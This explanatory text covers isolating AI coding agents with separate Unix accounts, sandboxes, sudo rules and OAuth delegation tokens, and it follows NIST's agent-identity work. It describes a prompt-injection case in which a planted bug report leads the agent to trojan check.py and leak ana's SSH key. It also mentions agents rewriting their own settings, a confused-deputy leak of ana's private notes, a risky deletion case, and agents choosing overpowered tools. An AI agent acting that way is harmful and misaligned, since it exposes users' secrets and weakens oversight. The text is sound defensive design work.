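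Kautz, Selman and colleagues (1994), in *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents*, describe a system for scheduling visits to their laboratory. The host of a visit had to announce it by e-mail, collect replies from people who wanted a meeting, fit their preferred times into a schedule and send it out. Their first agent for this job, visitorbot, had its own login account, and mail sent to that account started the program.

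Visitorbot could reach people only by mail. They had to fill in a form, and small editing errors often made it unusable. Everyone except the host objected to using the system at all. On-screen menus would prevent the editing errors, but visitorbot needed permission to open a window on someone else's display.

The second version added a *userbot* for each person. Kautz's was called kautzbot. Visitorbot mailed its questions to kautzbot, which displayed them with buttons to click and mailed back the answers.

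The userbots needed a way to receive mail. Some proposed agent systems would have searched a user's incoming mail for messages meant for the agent and deleted them, but users generally objected to letting a program delete their mail. A userbot with read-only access would have left the mailbox full of messages between programs.

Kautz and colleagues gave each userbot a mail alias, an address that passes its messages to a program. The program ran under its owner's uid, so it could open windows on the owner's screen. It could also read a directory called .bot, which the owner could make unreadable to other users and use for a personal schedule or unlisted phone numbers.

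A userbot thus had its own address but its owner's permissions. Because of the alias, it didn't need to delete the owner's mail, but on an ordinary Unix system it still could have. Kautz and colleagues limited the risk in the program itself, by having userbots handle only a few types of message, such as a request to choose from a list, and not run programs that arrived by mail.

### A second account on ana's machine

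Suppose an administrator creates an account called siteagent for ana's coding agent. It has uid 1002, since bob already has 1001, and belongs to group 2000, which maintains the website. A sudo rule lets ana run commands as siteagent, but no rule lets siteagent run commands as anyone else. Ana then opens the project directory to the group:

`chmod 2770 /home/ana/site`

The leading 2 is the *set-group-ID bit*, which makes new files in the directory belong to group 2000 instead of their creator's primary group. Ana also gives the group write permission on the existing files, which changes index.html from mode 640 to 660 and lets Bob edit it too.

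She starts the agent with `sudo -u siteagent agent`. Sudo sets all three uids to 1002, replaces her groups with siteagent's and by default removes most of her environment variables.

Making siteagent the owner of the agent's program file and setting the file's set-user-ID bit would work less well. The process would start with real uid 1000 and effective uid 1002, and a process may switch to any of its three uids, so the agent could return to 1000.

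| Request by the agent | With ana's uid | With siteagent's uid |
|---|---|---|
| read ana's private SSH key, mode 600 | allowed | refused |
| edit index.html | allowed | allowed, through the group |
| change the mode of index.html | allowed | refused |
| delete index.html | allowed | allowed |
| delete paper.tex from /home/ana/thesis | allowed | refused |
| read paper.tex, mode 444 | allowed | allowed |
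| send local mail | from ana | from siteagent |
| connect to another machine | allowed | allowed |
| end ana's text editor | allowed | refused |

**Files.** The agent can no longer delete the thesis, because siteagent can't write to the directory that holds it. But the agent can still read the thesis. Ana's umask of 022 lets everyone read most of the files she creates, and siteagent can pass through her home directory because its mode is 711.

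She could set mode 700 on each directory outside the project. She could also add an access control list entry that denies siteagent access to thesis, which was impossible while the agent shared her uid. Setting her home directory to 700 would also cut the agent off from site, unless she moved the project elsewhere.

Local mail sent by the agent now carries siteagent's address, in the Sender line if not in the From line. The agent also can't use a password that ana's mail reader keeps in a private file.

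**Network.** The kernel lets siteagent connect wherever ana can, including to her local test database, so the agent could still send her thesis to a stranger. But an administrator can now write a firewall rule for siteagent's uid, 1002, that doesn't affect ana's browser.

**Other processes.** The agent can't signal ana's programs or read their memory and environment. For the same reason, ana can't stop the agent with an ordinary `kill` from another terminal and has to run the command as siteagent through sudo. The kernel counts each account's processes separately, so an agent that starts too many no longer prevents ana's shell from starting more.

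The audit log also becomes more useful, because the record of a deletion by this agent has both auid 1000, which identifies ana's login, and uid 1002, which identifies the agent's account.

A second account can also protect the agent's settings. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could all rewrite their own settings when approvals were off. If ana owns the settings file and keeps it in a directory that siteagent can't write to, the agent can read the file but can't change or replace it.

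### Administration, ownership and credentials

Setting up the account requires administrator privileges, which were an obstacle for SodaBot too. Coen tried having incoming mail start the agent, but this generally required super-user access, and Unix systems differed too much to automate the installation. Developers today often administer their own laptops, but usually not university or company machines.

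With a umask of 022, new files have mode 644, so ana and the agent can read and delete each other's files but can't edit them in place. To fix this, both need a umask of 002, which gives new files mode 664, or a default access control list on the directory. Even then, ana can't change the mode of a file the agent owns, and a file she moves into site from elsewhere on the disk keeps its old group.

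By default, Git also won't run most commands in a repository that belongs to another user, so siteagent's git commands fail until someone lists ana's directory as safe in siteagent's git configuration.

The agent also lacks ana's credentials, so it can't push a commit with her SSH key. If she copies the key into siteagent's home directory, she gives back much of the access that the second account removed. She could instead create a new key that works only for the site's repository.

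Terok, the system that Vyskočil and colleagues built, generates a separate SSH key when the user sets up a project and asks the user to register it with the hosting site. Its credential vault keeps secrets outside the agent's environment and inserts them into outgoing requests, so the agent can use a secret without being able to read it.

A second account alone doesn't protect the agent's own secrets from the commands it runs. Every command that siteagent runs has uid 1002 and can read siteagent's files, including the API key for its paid language model. Li and colleagues report that coding agents commonly keep credentials in configuration files and environment variables, where the programs they start can read them.

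Containers and sandboxes can narrow an agent's access without a second account. Terok runs each task in a container that doesn't need root privileges. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that also runs without root privileges and restricts access to files, network connections and system calls. It can also undo changes to files.

Sandboxing tools can hide ana's thesis completely, which running the agent under siteagent's uid does not do. But if the sandbox has a gap and the process still has ana's uid, 1000, the ordinary permission check lets it reach everything ana can. An agent in a sandbox under its own uid would have to get past both the sandbox and the permission check.

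### Files that ana runs later

The agent can also reach ana's private files indirectly, by changing a program that she will run:

1. The agent reads a bug report that contains planted instructions and adds a few lines to check.py, which tests the links on the site.
2. The kernel allows the change because siteagent's group may write to the file.
3. Ana runs `python3 check.py` from her own shell.
4. The new process has uid 1000. It reads her private SSH key and sends it to the attacker.

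This is the Trojan horse from Jordan's guide, with the agent in place of the dishonest user. The program may run without Ana choosing it. Git runs scripts called *hooks* at certain moments, such as before a commit, and keeps them inside the repository's directory. Build files and editor settings can also contain commands. Git's ownership check doesn't help, because the repository belongs to ana.

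She could run all the project's code as siteagent too, but she would have to remember to do it every time. With Terok, the agent uploads its commits to a second copy of the repository, and the user decides which of them to pass on to the real one. Vyskočil and colleagues concede that checking the work isn't trivial, especially if the agent hides something in it. But the user at least reviews a finished piece of work instead of every small step.

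### Deletions inside the project

The kernel can now distinguish ana's requests from the agent's, but it can't determine which deletions she wants. Suppose the agent tries to delete ten files to free disk space. Six are in site, and ana would want five of them deleted. The other four are in private directories, and she wants to keep them all.

| | Wanted deletions that succeed | Unwanted deletions that succeed |
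|---|---|---|
| Agent with ana's uid | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with siteagent's uid | 5 | 1 |

That is a large improvement, but the remaining mistake may be the worst one. In the tidying scenario that Qu and colleagues tested, the directory the agent had to tidy contained the only copy of a live system's passwords.

The sticky bit can help here because the agent no longer owns ana's files. With mode 3770 on site, siteagent can delete its own files there but not hers, though it can still empty any of her files that the group can write to. The bit also blocks the five deletions she wanted if she owns those files. It interferes with normal editing too, because many programs, including git, replace a changed file with a new one instead of writing into the old one, and this counts as removing the old file's name.

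### An agent that serves several people

Suppose bob also starts using siteagent. Ana has let that account read her private notes on her colleagues' work because she wanted help with a report. Bob asks the agent what ana thinks of his pages. The agent opens her notes under uid 1002 and summarizes them for bob, who couldn't have opened them himself.

The agent has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used ana's authority to fulfil bob's request. The kernel has no information about who made the request. A separate account makes this mistake more likely, because each person who grants the account access increases what everyone else can ask the agent to do.

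Visitorbot largely avoided the problem. It served everyone, but each user's private information stayed with that user's own userbot, and visitorbot received only the answers. Kautz and colleagues also suggested that a userbot could give out its owner's home phone number only to faculty members and people in the owner's address book. The userbot would then have to verify who was asking, and the sender's address in an e-mail is easy to forge.

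Each person could also have a separate account for each agent, although five colleagues with three agents each would need fifteen accounts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) notes that traditional identity systems assume long-lived accounts for people, while agents are short-lived and may act for many users at once. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would check the identity and the evidence whenever the agent does something critical. This would make it easier to shut out an altered agent, but a service would still need to know which user the agent was acting for.

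### Accounts for programs in current systems

Android, which uses the Linux kernel, gives every app its own uid when the user installs it. A photo app therefore can't open a banking app's private files, even though the same person uses both. If several people share a device, the uid reflects both the person and the app:

`uid = 100000 × user number + app number`

App 10057 has uid 10057 for user 0 and uid 1010057 for user 10. The kernel still performs its usual check on a single uid.

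Apps also need permission to use things outside their own files, such as the camera. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that apps on Android and iOS declare their permissions in advance, and the user has to grant them.

This model fits a coding agent less well because the agent has to work on the same files as its user, while a banking app can do its job with its own files. An app's developer also knows beforehand what the app will need. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent's task comes from a user rather than a developer, and that this user describes it in ordinary language and may know little about security.

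In late 2025 Microsoft began previewing a Windows 11 feature that runs agents under separate accounts with limited rights. The user can give these agents access to personal folders such as Documents and Downloads. If ana kept her thesis in Documents and gave the agent access to it, she would face the same problem there as in site. OpenAI's Codex can also run its commands on Windows under separate accounts with few privileges.

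A hosted coding agent doesn't use ana's local account. GitHub's Copilot agent, for example, works on GitHub's machines under its own name. At its launch, it could upload changes only to branches (separate lines of development) that it had created, and the person who assigned a task couldn't be the independent reviewer who approved the result.

Many agents still use their user's credentials for remote services. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes authority that a user delegates from authority that an organisation issues to the agent's own identity. In its example, a coding agent connects to GitHub with a user's classic access token. If the token has the broad "repo" permission, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access.

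### Temporary privileges

An agent running under an account with few permissions will sometimes need more. Unix users get extra permissions one command at a time with sudo. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need a similar mechanism for each tool and task. An add-on that reports the weather shouldn't be able to read private mail, and one that edits spreadsheets doesn't need an unrestricted shell.

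Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's mail, calendar and files, and three similar agents. All four checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so an attacker who took control of the input processing could get around the check. One of the four, IronClaw, had a system of four permissions for its sandboxed tools, but Pirch and colleagues call that system coarse-grained.

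An administrator can already give siteagent a narrow privilege with sudo. This rule lets it restart the web server and nothing else:

`siteagent ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx`

The command must be one that can't start other programs. A similar rule for `python3` would let the agent run any script as the super-user.

Project Navi, a company that responded to a US government consultation on agent identity, proposes a separate broker for such grants. The agent, the broker and a privileged program that carries out approved actions each run in their own container. The broker grants permissions as "capability leases", with the user's informed consent.

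Any scheme of this kind depends on who approves the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but a user who approves nearly everything provides little protection. Agents don't reliably ask for the smallest privilege either. In a 544-scenario test the paper also cites, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time.

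### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Remote services can record more about a request than a uid. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program access a service on a user's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), distinguish two ways of doing this:

- **Impersonation.** The service can't tell the program from the user, within whatever limits the token sets.
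- **Delegation.** The program keeps its own identity, and the service knows that it is acting for the user.

An agent with ana's uid impersonates her in this sense. For delegation, her agent could get a token as follows:

1. Ana signs in to an *authorization server*, which issues tokens. It gives her a token with her name. The token may contain a field called `may_act`, which states that siteagent is allowed to act for her.
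2. The agent sends the server ana's token and a second one that identifies siteagent. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service.

If the agent sends only ana's token in step 2, the server can't issue a delegation token. With both, the new token might contain:

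```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://code.example",
  "exp": 1796137331,
  "sub": "ana@desk.example",
  "scope": "site:read site:write",
  "act": { "sub": "siteagent@desk.example" }
}
```

`iss` identifies the server that issued the token, `aud` identifies the service that should accept it, and `exp` gives the expiry time. The outer `sub` identifies the user, and the `sub` inside `act` identifies the agent. The `scope` field lists the permissions.

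A careful service could allow a request only if ana's permissions, siteagent's permissions and the token's scope all allow it. This would help with the agent that ana and bob share. If bob asks it for ana's notes, the token names bob as the user, so the service can refuse. But the standard leaves such policies to each service, and it can't stop an agent that holds both people's tokens from using ana's for bob's request.

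The standard can also describe a chain of programs. If siteagent passes some work to a testing service called tester, and tester exchanges the token for a new one, the new token's `act` field names tester, with siteagent nested inside it. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as being listed for information only. A rule that stops siteagent from publishing the site therefore wouldn't apply when tester makes the request, unless the authorization server had already limited the new token.

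If ana revokes her original token, that may not end the agent's access either. The exchange doesn't tie the agent's token closely to hers, so the agent's may keep working until it expires. Jones and colleagues suggest short lifetimes and narrow scopes to limit abuse.

Services don't yet use these fields consistently for agents. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards provide the building blocks but no common way to represent such relationships. That document is an individual proposal whose first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

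### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a specific user and record its actions under its own identity. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which could help a service judge a request that resulted from a stranger's text.

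A separate account doesn't solve several of the problems that the paper asks the public about. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorization. The token above has no field for what ana asked siteagent to do. Its scope permits the agent to write to the site, whether she asked for a repaired link or a new design. The agent could add a description of its purpose, but if it misunderstood her, the description would repeat the mistake.

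By August NIST was firmer about separate identities. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's blog, Fisher and Galluzzo (2026) call for each agent to have its own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

US and allied cybersecurity agencies also recommend a distinct identity for every agent, according to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech. They warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can still look legitimate in audit logs. A log that correctly names siteagent shows which account acted, but not whether an attacker had misled the agent.

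The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The concept paper limits the project's first phase to agents inside companies and other organisations, where administrators control both the agents and the systems they use. The project may later cover agents that individuals run for themselves, like ana's.
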